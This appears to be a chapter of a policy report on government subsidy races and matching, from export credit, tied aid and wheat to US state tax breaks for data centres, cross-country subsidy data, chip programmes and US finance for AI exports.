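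The fall in tied aid also did not last in cash terms. EXIM's figures for 2025 imply that Arrangement members gave about $10 billion of tied aid in 2024, slightly more than the 1991 total. But the 1991 total would be about $21 billion in 2024 prices, and the two series may not count the same things.

### How the matching worked in practice

An American exporter competing against a foreign tied-aid offer applied to EXIM, which first proposed that all participants agree to offer no aid for the project. If another government refused, EXIM could issue a letter saying it was willing to match the offer. The letter provided no money and was meant to persuade the rival government to withdraw its aid, so that bidding could continue on commercial terms. EXIM made a formal matching offer only if the rival persisted.

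Between January 1991 and February 2002, the United States approved matching foreign tied-aid offers in 73 cases. American exporters won 27 of those contracts and lost 37, and the rest were unresolved. EXIM committed $939 million to 26 of the cases, including $502 million in 1991, the year of the Helsinki negotiations. That timing is consistent with the fund being designed for bargaining. The fund was far too small to match every offer. In early 2002 it had $288 million available, while the tied-aid offers notified in the previous year totaled $3.4 billion.

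GAO, the source of these figures, also recorded a disagreement between the US Treasury and EXIM about the effects of matching. The Treasury feared that routinely matching permitted offers would lead other donors to increase their aid again, and it believed that American exporters gained far more from the rules than they could from any fund. EXIM did not share this fear and wanted to help more exporters. After reading GAO's draft, the Treasury complained that nobody had asked EXIM to justify its view. GAO published no test of either position.

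Austria offered tied aid for irrigation equipment in the Chinese province of Xinjiang, where an American firm already sold on commercial terms. EXIM wanted to match the offer, but the Treasury refused because it thought the American firm would win later orders anyway. The Treasury did warn Austria that it would support matching if such offers continued.

The second case involved medical equipment for Ghana, where Spain and Austria had both offered aid. The Treasury worried that Ghana might use the American money for the original hospitals and move the European money to others. Total tied aid would then rise even though each match was exact. A government can do this more easily with X-ray machines or servers than with a single power station. The Treasury eventually agreed to match, with misgivings, but EXIM cancelled the offer in 2001.

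In 2002 Congress ended the Treasury's control over individual cases and gave the decisions to EXIM, subject to the president's judgement. EXIM had authorised only two matching cases since the start of 2000.

### Lending outside the rules

The Arrangement restrained its members, but they supplied a shrinking share of the world's official export finance. By EXIM's count, the share that followed OECD rules fell from 100% in 1999 to just over a third in 2014. EXIM uses this figure to argue for its own importance, and the 100% looks too round to be exact, but other evidence also suggests a decline. The USCC's *Export Assistance and the China Challenge* (2012) reported that in 2010 EXIM thought Chinese export finance "could well total over $100 billion a year", when EXIM itself was lending or guaranteeing about $20 billion.

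*The Geopolitics of Industrial Policy* (Matray, Müller and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of export credit so far, combining eight sources, including project records for China and India. By the mid-2010s China was providing more medium- and long-term export credit than all OECD countries combined. Its lending had begun to grow rapidly by the mid-2000s, well before it announced the Belt and Road Initiative, its overseas infrastructure programme, in 2013. American lending was unusually low from 2015 to 2019 because EXIM was almost fully shut down.

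Matray and colleagues also found that when the OECD raises a country's risk score, which obliges Arrangement members to charge it more, members lend less and lenders outside the Arrangement, if anything, lend more. This is the third-exporter problem from the server model. But Chinese and Western lenders have few top customers in common, so much of the growth in China's lending probably did not come at the members' direct expense. Political motives mattered too, since both groups lend more to countries whose United Nations votes resemble those of their own governments.

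Many members created new programmes that the Arrangement does not cover, such as investment insurance and loans without a formal export contract. Since 2012, finance under the Arrangement had declined while support outside it grew by a similar amount, according to ECDPM's *Using official export support in a crisis*. EXIM estimated that "national interest" lending by China and two Arrangement members, Japan and South Korea, had doubled in five years.

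The members also loosened the rules in 2023, raising the normal maximum repayment period to 15 years, from 8.5 years for rich countries and 10 for others. For the ministry's data-centre loan, the five extra years would add about $4 million of subsidy. An OECD official told Atkins, in *Coming to an Arrangement*, that the ten-year limit dated from a time when OECD countries dominated the market, and that "now you have other competitors". Governments had tried to bring those competitors into a wider agreement, but the United States, the EU, Japan and others abandoned the talks in 2020 over "significantly divergent" positions.

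In 2019 the United States revived matching on a larger scale when Congress ordered EXIM to "directly neutralize" Chinese export subsidies through a new programme, and named AI among the industries to support. Angola, Africa's largest borrower from China, received some of the first big loans, including $900 million for solar power in 2023. Unlike the War Chest, the programme did not support a negotiation that was likely to produce an agreement.

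### Wheat

The European Community moved first in the wheat contest. It guaranteed its farmers a high price, and from the 1960s it paid exporters a "refund" to cover the difference between that price and the world price. As European harvests grew, the Community turned from an importer of wheat into a major exporter. The American share of world wheat exports fell from nearly half in 1981 to under a third in 1985. European refunds contributed to this fall, but so did a very strong dollar and American law, which kept domestic grain prices above what foreign buyers would pay.

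In May 1985 the US Department of Agriculture launched the Export Enhancement Program. It gave exporters a bonus, at first in surplus grain from government stores and later in cash, for each tonne they sold in chosen countries. It first targeted markets such as Algeria and Egypt, where European export subsidies had displaced American sales. Within two years the department had extended the bonuses to the Soviet Union and China, turning a response to subsidies in particular markets into a general discount for large buyers.

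The European system already worked like an automatic promise to match. Suppose the guaranteed price is $180 a tonne and the world price is $120, so the refund is $60. If American bonuses push the world price down to $110, officials must pay $70 to keep exports moving. In the server model, the certainty of being matched removes the reason to subsidise first. But the Americans wanted to make the European policy unaffordable, so in the wheat market that certainty gave them an additional reason to subsidise, because every dollar they took off the world price raised the Community's bill on all its exports.

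The programme was also costly for the United States, which paid about $7 billion in bonuses in the first decade and more than $1 billion in the most expensive year. European refunds for all farm products were about 10 billion ecus (the euro's predecessor) a year in the early 1990s. Giovanni Anania, Mary Bohman and Colin Carter modelled the wheat market in 1992 and found the American programme an expensive way to raise exports. Importing countries got cheaper bread. Australia, Argentina and Canada could not afford to compete and lost income. In 1986 they helped form the Cairns Group of farm exporters to demand an end to the subsidies.

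The Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations that created the WTO, limited farm export subsidies from 1995. Rich countries had six years to cut their spending on these subsidies by 36% and the volume of subsidised exports by 21%. Negotiators measured the cuts from average levels in 1986 to 1990, in the middle of the subsidy contest, so the governments that had subsidised most kept the largest allowances. A government that expects a cap based on past spending therefore has a reason to spend more before the cap is set.

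American officials had said that the bonuses would make Europe negotiate, and Europe did agree to limits it had long resisted, but the Community had strong reasons of its own. Farm spending dominated its budget, and in 1992 it decided to cut the guaranteed price of cereals by about 30%, which shrank the refund per tonne regardless of what the United States did. High world prices in 1995 and 1996 then made wheat export subsidies largely unnecessary on both sides. The United States almost stopped paying bonuses, and Congress repealed the programme in 2008. The EU stopped paying refunds in the early 2010s, and in 2015 WTO members agreed to abolish farm export subsidies.

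That was 30 years after the American programme began. European farmers kept most of their support because the 1992 reform compensated them with direct payments. The contest over export subsidies ended partly because governments found another way to support the same farmers.

### States bidding for companies

Mississippi began selling bonds in 1936 to build factories for companies that moved there, and other states copied it. Cailin Slattery and Owen Zidar estimated in 2020 that state and local governments spend at least $30 billion a year on business incentives. The economist Timothy Bartik found that the typical incentive roughly tripled between 1990 and 2015.

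Most of the money states spend on tax incentives goes to companies that would have come anyway. Bartik reviewed the research and estimated that incentives change between 2% and 25% of location decisions. A state that spends $10,000 for each job it announces therefore pays between $40,000 and $500,000 for each job the incentive attracts. In 2009, Daniel Wilson found that state tax credits for research raised research spending within the state, but that nearly all of the increase came at the expense of other states.

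Robert Chirinko and Daniel Wilson found in 2017 that when other states cut their taxes on capital, a state tended to tax capital slightly more. They used four decades of data on the taxation of investment in 48 states. A simple comparison showed states moving together, but the relationship reversed once they allowed for delayed responses and for events that affected every state at the same time. They called this pattern a seesaw instead of a race to the bottom. The server model predicts the same kind of response. However, Chirinko and Wilson's data cover general tax rules and not the deals that governors negotiate with individual companies, where a rival's bid matters most.

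### The Kansas–Missouri truce

Kansas City lies on the border between Missouri and Kansas, so a company can change states without its staff moving house. From 2009 Kansas let firms that brought in jobs keep up to 95% of the state income tax withheld from those workers' pay, and Missouri offered similar incentives. The cinema chain AMC moved its head office to the Kansas side, and the restaurant chain Applebee's moved its head office to the Missouri side.

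The Hall Family Foundation, a local charity, calculated that over about a decade the two states gave up about $335 million to move roughly 12,000 jobs across the state line, leaving Kansas with a net gain of about 1,200. That is about $280,000 of public money for each net job Kansas gained, and the metropolitan area as a whole gained no jobs.

In 2014, Missouri passed a law to stop subsidising moves from the Kansas side of the border if Kansas did the same within two years, but Kansas did not adopt matching terms in time. Missouri passed a second law in 2019, and the new Kansas governor, Laura Kelly, responded with an executive order that August. Both states stopped giving incentives for existing jobs that moved between the border counties. They could still subsidise new jobs, and cities could still offer their own tax breaks.

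The truce had unusual advantages. It had only two members, both could see where a company's staff worked, and local business leaders had campaigned for it. Yet the two states still bid against each other when the prize was large enough. In 2024 Kansas expanded a bond programme to pay up to 70% of the cost of a stadium for Kansas City's professional teams, which played on the Missouri side. Missouri responded in June 2025 with an offer to pay up to half. The truce covered job incentives, not stadium bonds, so neither state formally broke it. Missouri's truce law reached its expiry date that August, and in December the Chiefs football team announced that it would move to a $3 billion stadium in Kansas, with the public paying about 60% of the cost.

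### Tax breaks for data centres

The state tax incentive closest to AI is the sales tax exemption for data centres' computers. About 36 states offer it, usually on condition that the owner invests a minimum amount. The exemption matters more for a data centre than for a factory, because servers make up most of a data centre's cost and the owner replaces them every few years. At a tax rate of 6%, a state gives up $60 million on $1 billion of servers, and another $60 million when the owner spends the same amount replacing them.

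Most of these exemptions have no yearly limit, so their cost rises with AI investment even without new legislation. Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, gave up about $930 million in tax revenue in the 2023 financial year and about $1.6 billion in 2025. Texas first estimated that its exemption would cost $130 million in 2025, then raised the estimate to $1 billion. Export credit subsidies grew in a similar way in the 1970s, when governments kept their interest rates fixed while market rates rose.

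Officials defend the exemptions by pointing to other states, and they may be right about some projects. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment that received the exemption would have gone elsewhere without it. Georgia's state auditors, however, judged that most of the building under their state's exemption would have happened anyway. Neither estimate comes from an experiment. An exemption's effect also depends on what other states offer. When 36 states have one, it no longer gives any of them an advantage over the others, though a state without one may still lose business.

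This fear has hindered attempts to withdraw the exemptions. Georgia's legislature voted in 2024 to suspend new ones for two years, but Governor Brian Kemp vetoed the bill. Minnesota ended its exemption for data centres' electricity in 2025, but the same law extended its equipment exemption from 20 years to 35. Early in 2026 the governor of Arizona called for a repeal, the governor of Illinois proposed a two-year pause, and Virginia's Senate proposed a budget that would end the state's exemption in 2027, eight years early. These were opening positions in negotiations with other politicians, and each state would be acting alone.

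Anger about electricity bills and lost revenue prompted these proposals, not an agreement between states or a rival's threat to match. Tax breaks could shrink without an agreement if many states reach the limit of what they will tolerate at about the same time. A state that kept its exemption would then gain an advantage.

### Why some contests ended

| Contest | First mover | What rivals matched | What changed its course | Other causes at work |
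|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export credit rates | Disputed | Interest rates and loan lengths | Common minimum rates, later tied to the market | Oil shock, budget deficits |
| Tied aid | European donors, in the American view | Single offers | Helsinki rules, after an American threat | Relabelling of aid |
| Wheat | European Community | Price per tonne, by market | Uruguay Round limits | European reform, high grain prices |
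| Kansas and Missouri | Disputed | Tax breaks for moved jobs | Two-state truce, now lapsed | Business campaign, new governor |
| Data centres | Several states | Sales-tax exemptions | No general limit yet | AI investment, electricity prices |

Governments agreed on lasting subsidy limits where they could measure different offers in the same unit. For export credit, they set a minimum interest rate and a method for calculating the subsidy in a loan. For farm exports, they measured subsidies by tonnes exported and money spent. US states have no common measure for a tax exemption whose cost depends on how many servers a company decides to buy.

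The members of each lasting agreement supplied most of the market when they signed it. The export credit Arrangement held while its members did nearly all the official lending, and its rules loosened after China's lending outgrew theirs. A truce between two states could stop them from using tax incentives to draw companies across their border within one city, but it could do little to limit tax exemptions for data centres while more than 30 other states offered the same exemption.

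Who controls the money may matter just as much. The Treasury in practice controlled the War Chest, and it wanted an agreement and had no exporters to please, so it could use matching as a threat and then stop. A governor who matches another state's offer gets credit for the new jobs and has little to gain from a national limit. EXIM's mission likewise gives it more reason to match than to hold back.

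These comparisons can't establish that matching caused the restraint. There are only five cases and more possible explanations than that, and whenever governments agreed, high interest rates, strained budgets or rising grain prices also encouraged restraint. The sample is also skewed, because historians write about subsidy races that were large enough to alarm people, and a threat that stopped a race before it began would leave almost no trace. In the two clearest American examples, tied aid and wheat, the United States faced allies that had many other reasons to settle. China has fewer such reasons, and it has never accepted the export credit rules that those allies helped to write.

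## What cross-country subsidy data show

A database that includes small and forgotten subsidies gives a fairer sample than a handful of well-known subsidy races. Global Trade Alert, a Swiss research group, has kept such a database since 2009, and economists have used it to measure how often one major power subsidizes a product soon after another does. This happens very often, but it is harder to say how often it would happen if governments ignored each other.

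### How a measure enters the count

Global Trade Alert records a measure if a government adopts it unilaterally, it changes how foreign firms fare against domestic ones, and it is likely to affect trade noticeably. The measure must also be in force or have a definite start date. Staff note its date, type and the level of government behind it, and identify the products it affects by six-digit customs code.

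The New Industrial Policy Observatory, which Global Trade Alert runs with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), identifies the industrial policies in this database. A measure qualifies if the government gave a reason such as national security or climate change, if it affects a product on a list of strategic goods, or if it is a formal industrial strategy. *Industrial Policy Is Adapting to Crises, but Remains Hard to Implement Effectively* (Jakubik, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 52,000 such measures in 75 countries since 2009.

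Nobody had coded governments' reasons for the years before 2023, so Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *Industrial Policy Since the Great Financial Crisis*, trained a language model on the 2023 entries and used it to infer the reasons for earlier ones. In tests, at least 80% of the reasons the model assigned matched those of human coders, but it missed a quarter of the supply-chain security cases the coders had found.

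Every entry counts as one, whatever its size. Global Trade Alert's *Southern Chinese city announces subsidy standards for certain local firms* records a grant scheme in the city of Jieyang. Its *2018 Catalogue of specific firms to benefit from 'smart manufacturing' support programme* records a national government scheme but adds the same amount to China's total. The observatory has collected amounts systematically only since 2023, so for most of the period the count could have risen while spending fell.

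The database also leaves out subsidies that began before November 2008 and technical standards, which can favour domestic firms at no cost to the government. Recent entries can also be vague. Risse (2026) reports in *State Aid, Unspecified* that nearly one in five subsidy programmes adopted since 2020 does not specify how the government will deliver the money.

Coding decisions affect which countries appear most active. China is among the top three in the observatory's data, but most of its subsidy entries come from companies' disclosures. When Réka Juhász and colleagues classified the same database without those entries, China dropped out of their top ten. The *IndustrialPolicy Codebook*, a guide to sorting the entries by their stated aim, puts retaliatory measures in a separate category, so researchers who follow it may exclude some of the clearest cases of one government responding to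 another. Hanming Fang and colleagues instead analysed about 3 million Chinese government documents. By their count, new industrial policies in China levelled off around 2017 and 2018, whereas Global Trade Alert's count for China jumps around 2020.

Most of the studies that follow rely on customs codes, which cover only goods, so they can include subsidies for AI servers but not for cloud services or AI models. They also can't include a cloud company's free credits, because those aren't a government measure.

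### How often one subsidy follows another

Martín Espejo (2026), in *Industrial Policy as Market-Shaping Competition*, calculated following rates for China, the European Union and the United States, meaning the share of each jurisdiction's subsidies that came within twelve months of a rival's subsidy for the same product. From 2009 to 2016 the rates ranged from roughly one-third to two-thirds. After 2020 they often exceeded 60% to 80%, particularly when China or the United States had moved first. Martín Espejo concludes that subsidy competition is escalating and adds that rising public debt has not slowed it.

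*The Return of Industrial Policy in Data* (Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) reports how often a rival subsidised the same product after a first mover did, for each pair of first mover and rival from 2021 to 2023. On average, the rival did so within twelve months for 73.8% of the first mover's subsidies. The paper also reports the share of subsidies after which the rival restricted imports of the product.

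| First mover | Responder | New subsidy within 6 months | Within 12 months | Within 24 months | Import curb within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | EU | 84% | 93% | 98% | 68% |
| China | United States | 71% | 82% | 93% | 73% |
| EU | China | 48% | 66% | 74% | 17% |
| EU | United States | 65% | 72% | 79% | 46% |
| United States | China | 37% | 55% | 60% | 25% |
| United States | EU | 70% | 74% | 79% | 61% |

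China's subsidies drew the most responses, which is consistent with the other two matching China. But the number may also be high because the EU figures combine 27 countries, and a subsidy from any of them counts as a response. China also concentrates its subsidies on strategic products, which the others often subsidise anyway.

Companies' disclosures may also distort Martín Espejo's following rates. Chinese firms report their subsidies every year, so entries for their products can recur annually. Almost any American or European subsidy for those products would then fall within twelve months of a Chinese one.

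### How much could be coincidence

Suppose a government subsidises a product at random moments, λ times a year on average, and takes no notice of its rivals. The chance that at least one of its subsidies falls within any given twelve months is

1 − e^(−λ).

This comes to 63% if λ is 1 and 86% if λ is 2. An average of one subsidy a year for each product is plausible. The customs system has about 5,200 six-digit codes, so a government would reach that average by adopting 520 subsidies a year that each cover ten codes.

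Following rates also rise when governments become more active overall, even if they are no more responsive to their rivals. Martín Espejo counts about 1,100 measures a year before 2020 and nearly 1,900 a year in 2022–24. These totals include trade restrictions, but if subsidies grew in proportion and evenly across products, a following rate of 45% would rise to 64%. The early range of one-third to two-thirds would become 50% to 85%, about what Martín Espejo found after 2020.

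The growth was uneven. *Subsidising the Chokepoint* (Martín Espejo, 2026) reports that the share of American subsidy measures covering at least one advanced or dual-use product (one with both civilian and military uses) rose from 33% in 2009–16 to 76% in 2020–22. If the total number of American subsidies grew by 73%, as in the calculation above, the number covering such products nearly quadrupled. For those products, the same arithmetic would raise a following rate of 45% to 91%.

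The timing of responses looks like better evidence of matching. After 70% of American subsidies, the EU subsidised the same product within six months. If the EU subsidised every product at the same random rate, that share would rise to 91% within twelve months and 99% within 24. The actual figures are 74% and 79%, so responses bunch soon after the American move, as they would if Europe were reacting to it.

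But the bunching has a simpler explanation. Some products attract subsidies all the time and others almost never. If the EU subsidised three-quarters of the products at random, five times a year each, and never subsidised the rest, the three rates would be 69%, 74% and 75%, close to the real ones. The data also end in December 2023, so American subsidies from that year had little time to draw a late response.

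Events that affect every country also cause subsidies to bunch together. The pandemic, the chip shortage and Russia's invasion of Ukraine gave many governments reasons to subsidise the same products in the same months. Jakubik and colleagues counted at least 305 measures that governments attributed to the war in the Middle East in the war's first two months. Two governments that subsidised the same product because of that war would appear to be following each other.

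Broad product codes also create false matches. One six-digit code covers processors and controllers, from washing machine chips to some of the most advanced processors. A Chinese grant for car controllers and an American grant for AI processors could therefore count as subsidies for the same product. A large programme can also list hundreds of codes, so two unrelated programmes could produce hundreds of matches.

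This doesn't prove that governments ignore each other, because the calculation takes each government's level of activity as given, and that level may have risen because rivals became more active. A better test would compare how often a government subsidises a product just after a rival's move with how often it does so at other times, while allowing for worldwide shocks. Martín Espejo reports no such comparison and presents the following rates as a description.

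### Regressions on rivals' earlier measures

Two IMF papers come closer to that test. In their 2024 paper, Evenett and colleagues found that countries adopted more new measures in 2023 for products on which other countries had adopted more in 2022. They allowed for each country's existing export strength in a product and for general differences between countries and between broad sectors. They used a Poisson method, which suits data with many zeros, because about 84% of the country-product combinations had no new measures.

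This result can't show whether governments match rivals' subsidies or independently favor the same products. Nearly every country faces the same number of foreign measures for a given product, as the paper acknowledges, so either behavior would produce the correlation.

The October 2025 paper uses data from 2009 to 2023 and estimates

ΔM = βR + controls + fixed effects.

ΔM is the yearly change in a country's measures for a product. R is the average number of measures other countries had for that product the year before, weighted by their exports of it. The controls are

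- how far the country relies on geopolitically distant suppliers for the product;
- how concentrated its suppliers are;
- its export strength in the product, and the recent change in it;
- the measures it already has.

The fixed effects remove whatever affected one country in a given year, whatever affected one product worldwide in a given year, and any lasting tendency of a country to favour a product. A chip shortage that hit all countries equally would therefore not affect β.

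Evenett and colleagues estimated β at −0.31 for 2009–15, −0.38 for 2014–20, 0.16 for 2015–21 and 0.45 for 2017–23. The last figure means that a country's yearly change was 0.45 measures higher when other exporters had one more measure on average. The negative values fit the server model, in which a government's best reply to a larger rival subsidy is to reduce its own slightly. The positive values fit the network-goods model of Hashimzade and Sun, in which a larger subsidy by one government encourages the other to raise its own. The IMF paper describes the change from negative to positive values as suggestive of tit-for-tat.

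The change is so sudden that it calls for caution. β jumps from −0.38 in 2014–20 to 0.16 in 2015–21, though the two periods differ by only a year at each end. If governments had gradually become more responsive, β would have risen more smoothly. Something unusual about 2021, such as the recovery from the pandemic, may explain much of the jump.

Another problem is that R leaves out a country's own measures. Suppose China has half of the world's exports of a product and 10 measures for it, the United States has 30% and 4 measures, and the EU has 20% and 2 measures. R is then 3.2 for China, 7.7 for the United States and 7.8 for the EU. China's R is the lowest because China has the most measures, and they count only towards the other two figures. The fixed effects remove what is common to a product in a given year, leaving only differences like these between countries. So β may partly reflect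 a country's own past activity, even though the regression controls for it.

The paper's other estimates are weaker. Estimated separately for rich and developing countries, β is negative for both groups before 2020 and close to zero for both afterwards. When measures are separated by motive, β is positive only for those concerning national security and supply chains, and it falls from 0.011 before 2020 to 0.004 after. It is negative in both periods for measures concerning climate and competitiveness. The evidence is therefore stronger that countries stopped holding back where rivals were active than that they began to match them.

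Even a reliably positive β would not necessarily mean that countries match each other's subsidies, because the regression counts all trade-distorting measures together. A country that answered a foreign subsidy with a tariff would raise β as much as one that answered with a subsidy.

### Import barriers as a response

Governments do often restrict imports after a foreign subsidy. Martín Espejo finds that by 2023–24, for several pairs among China, the EU and the United States, more than half of new import barriers came within a year of a subsidy by the country they targeted. In the 2021–23 figures above, the EU and the United States restricted imports after about 70% of Chinese subsidies, while China did so after 17% of European and 25% of American ones.

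The EU, the United States and China each have a preferred way of responding to rivals' subsidies. Martín Espejo (2025) studied these responses in *The Architecture of Defensive Responses*, using data from 2017 to 2025. The EU opened anti-dumping or anti-subsidy cases within a year of 17% of Chinese subsidies. Within two years, American tariffs followed 44% of Chinese subsidies, and Chinese tariffs followed 42% of American subsidies but only 16% of European ones.

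Coincidental timing is an even bigger problem here. The United States raised tariffs on a large share of Chinese goods in 2018 and 2019, and on nearly all of them in 2025. Any Chinese subsidy in the two years before such an increase would appear to have provoked it.

*Industrial policy and retaliatory protection under the WTO* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that subsidies cause some import duties. The researchers matched Chinese firms to the anti-dumping and anti-subsidy cases that foreign governments brought against China from 2000 to 2016. Within a case, some exporters get their own lower duty and the rest pay a general rate, so the researchers could compare firms that sold the same product to the same country at the same time but had received different subsidies. They used subsidies from the three years before each case to reduce the risk that the duties had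 caused the subsidies.

Firms with larger subsidies faced higher duties and were less likely to get the lower individual rate. Among firms under investigation, an extra subsidy worth 1% of output added about 0.26 percentage points to the duty. For the average Chinese firm it added only 0.1 points, because most firms are never investigated. The duties cancelled about 22% of the extra revenue growth from the subsidies.

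Feng and colleagues suggest that these duties were too small to deter China overall, though the most heavily subsidised firms paid far more. The deterrent is weaker still because unsubsidised firms that exported the same products also faced higher duties.

Subsidies also outlast many of the trade barriers that governments impose in response. Nearly all subsidies in Martín Espejo's data were still in force after a year, compared with about two-thirds of the EU's import restrictions since 2020. The end of a tariff is therefore weak evidence of restraint if the subsidy continues.

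### What the subsidies did to trade

Rotunno, Ruta and Verma (2026), in *Industrial Policy and Trade Tensions in Strategic Sectors*, estimated the effect of these subsidies on trade. They needed subsidy amounts as well as the number of measures, so they used entries from 2023 and 2024 to estimate the amount associated with each additional measure, and applied that ratio to earlier years. By their estimates, direct subsidies from 2015 to 2023 averaged 1.8% of value added in China's goods industries, 1.3% in the United States and 0.6% in the EU. Worldwide, direct subsidies rose from 0.5% of value added in 2015 to 1.8% in 2023 in strategic sectors, and from 0.5% to 0.9% in other sectors.

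The method assigns the same value to every measure, so it has the same weaknesses as the counts. It also excludes tax breaks and cheap loans, which make up much of the support that Chinese firms receive.

Rotunno and colleagues then put the changes in subsidy rates into a model of world trade in which industries become more productive as they grow. In this model, if China alone had raised its subsidies after 2015, its exports in strategic sectors would eventually be about 12% higher, compared with about 2% for the EU or the United States acting alone. China gains more partly because it favoured industries such as electronics, where growth raises productivity most, while more of the Western subsidies went to sectors such as farming.

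The size of these effects depends heavily on how much productivity rises with scale. When all countries raise their subsidies and productivity doesn't depend on scale, China's strategic exports rise by only 5%. With a higher set of published estimates of this scale effect, they rise by more than 40%.

China's subsidies alone reduce American and European exports in strategic sectors by about 2%. When every country raises its subsidies, the reduction is about 1%, so Western subsidies seem to have recovered roughly half the loss. In electronics, the reduction is as much as 7%.

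The world is worse off when all countries subsidise. Wages rise in most countries, but the subsidies cost more than the wage gains. When the tariffs that the United States and China had in force by March 2026 are added, world real income is 0.3% lower. Rotunno and colleagues assume perfect competition, which rules out the worldwide gain that matched subsidies brought in the server model.

The model estimates the effects of subsidies and takes each country's subsidies as given, so its results are the same whether Washington subsidised chips to match Beijing, to create jobs or to please a lobby. Rotunno and colleagues leave the question of how governments respond to each other to future research.

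The estimates cast some doubt on the idea that the West matched China product by product. All three powers now concentrate their subsidy measures on strategic products, but the estimated value of American and European subsidies, as a share of value added, was still higher in other sectors.

### The semiconductor programmes

Matching seems most obvious in semiconductors. The table shows the largest national programmes of the three powers. All the sums except the American one come from Martín Espejo.

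| Date | Programme | Announced size | Main stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | China's "Big Fund", phase one | ¥138.7 billion | Less dependence on imported chips |
| October 2019 | Big Fund, phase two | ¥204.1 billion | The same, with more for equipment and materials |
| August 2022 | US CHIPS and Science Act | $52.7 billion for chips | Secure supply, national security, competition with China |
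| September 2023 | European Chips Act | €43 billion, public and private | Protection from shortages, a fifth of world output by 2030 |
| May 2024 | Big Fund, phase three | ¥344 billion | Self-reliance |

The twelve-month rule gives odd results for this sequence. The American law came almost three years after China's second phase, and the European law came 13 months after the American one, so neither would count as following. China's third phase would count, because it came eight months after the European Chips Act, though Europe is less likely than the United States to have provoked it. The database also includes individual awards, which produce many more pairs than these five programmes.

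Whether Europe or the United States acted first depends on the dates used. The European Commission proposed its chips law in February 2022, six months before the American law passed. But the US Senate had already voted for about $52 billion in June 2021, so European officials knew the US was planning chip subsidies.

Martín Espejo calls the Inflation Reduction Act the main catalyst for Europe's turn towards strategic subsidies. This is plausible for clean technology, where the EU introduced matching aid. But the EU proposed its chips law before the Act passed, so the Act can't explain that proposal. When the Commission reviews aid for a chip factory, it mainly considers whether Europe already has a comparable plant and whether the company would build the factory without aid. It doesn't base approval on a foreign subsidy offer.

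The evidence that the United States was responding to other countries is stronger. Supporters of the CHIPS Act argued that foreign incentives made factories cheaper to build in Asia, and the law limits how much recipients can expand advanced production in China for ten years. But those incentives came from Taiwan and South Korea as well as China, and the 2021 chip shortage gave Congress a separate reason to act. The law also did not copy any rival's terms, since it combined grants with a 25% tax credit, while the Big Fund mostly buys shares in companies.

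China's later phases may have been a response to export controls more than to rivals' subsidies. The United States restricted sales of technology to Huawei in May 2019, five months before the second phase, and restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. A country that can't buy chips has a reason to subsidise its own even if no rival subsidises anything, and data on subsidies alone would not show this cause.

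Large offers have not always produced factories. Germany pledged nearly €10 billion towards an Intel plant in Magdeburg, which Intel cancelled in July 2025. Intel has also delayed the opening of its Ohio factories from 2025 to 2030 or 2031, despite $7.86 billion in CHIPS Act grants to the company.

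## Government finance for AI exports and computing power

Most of the data on following rates stop in 2023 or 2024, before any government had a programme designed to finance AI exports. The United States ordered one in July 2025 and named its first export packages in November 2026. That record is short enough to check each step for signs that officials were responding to a particular foreign offer. Egypt is the only case in which the American government responded to a known rival bid, and neither side has published its financing terms.

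### The 2019 mandate to counter Chinese finance

EXIM's current mission began with the argument that the United States should match other countries' export finance. Donald Trump opposed the bank as a candidate in 2015 but by April 2017 had changed his mind about export finance. "When other countries give it, we lose a tremendous amount of business," he told an interviewer, according to Clarion's *Concerns Over China Bring the Fading U.S. Lending Agency Back to Life* (2019). In December 2019 he signed a law that renewed the bank for seven years and directed it to focus on the challenge from China.

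The law created the Program on China and Transformational Exports. EXIM can use it to neutralise a Chinese subsidy when export credit or tied aid from China supports a competing product. It can also use it to advance American leadership over China in listed industries, including AI, semiconductors and high-performance computing. The law joins these two purposes with the word "or", so an AI exporter can qualify without facing a Chinese bid. In both cases, EXIM should offer terms fully competitive with China's, as far as practicable.

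The law does not specify what proof of a Chinese subsidy EXIM needs. For most loans, the bank relies on applicants to state what competition they face. The OECD Arrangement requires it to verify a rival's offer only if its own loan would exceed the Arrangement's limits. EXIM also needs a reasonable assurance of repayment, so it cannot match a Chinese loan to a borrower it expects to default.

EXIM used the mandate to relax its rules on foreign parts. An exporter normally needs 85% American content to get the largest possible loan, but since December 2020 the threshold for the listed industries has been 51%. The seller of a $100 million AI system can therefore buy $49 million of it abroad instead of $15 million, with no reduction in the loan. The change brought EXIM's rules closer to those of export credit agencies in Europe and Asia, which had long accepted more foreign content, and it applies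 whether or not a foreign competitor has bid for the contract.

The 2019 law also set EXIM a goal of reserving at least 20% of its lending authority for the China programme, or $27 billion of its $135 billion ceiling. The National describes the goal as 20% of the bank's portfolio, which would be only about $7 billion of the financing EXIM has outstanding. The goal is to set money aside, and exporters may never request the loans. In October 2025, EXIM (2025) cited the China programme as its basis for financing AI exports.

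### From the 2025 order to the first 33 packages

Trump signed Executive Order 14320 on 23 July 2025. It directed the Commerce Department to create a programme for full-stack export packages, which combine AI hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. The order's aims were to extend American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on technology from America's adversaries. Both are reasons to promote American AI even if no foreign government finances its competitors.

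| Date | American step | Rival or reason given | Known foreign offer answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | EXIM's China mandate | Chinese subsidies, or leadership in listed industries | Not required for AI |
| July 2025 | Order on AI exports | Dependence on adversaries' technology | None |
| April 2026 | Call for full-stack packages | Foreign competition in the target market | Not required |
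| May 2026 | EXIM's ExportAI programme | Unnamed competitors | None |
| August 2026 | Attempt to assemble a bid in Egypt | Huawei | A bid, with unpublished credit terms |
| November 2026 | First 33 packages chosen | Chinese companies in general | None named |
| November 2026 | Permission to export chips to Qatar | American leadership | None named |

In October 2025 the International Trade Administration (2025), the Commerce Department's export agency, asked the public how to design the programme. It accepted applications from April to June 2026. Its *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) required each group of companies to name at least one target country or region and the relevant foreign competition there, but not a buyer, a contract or a rival's terms. Officials said an application would generally be stronger if a buyer was choosing between American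 technology and technology from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China.

A "pre-set" package is therefore a standing offer that American diplomats can show to many governments, so it is quicker to use than a match negotiated after a rival has bid. But because the package exists before any rival offer, the rules do not tie its generosity to a competitor's proposal.

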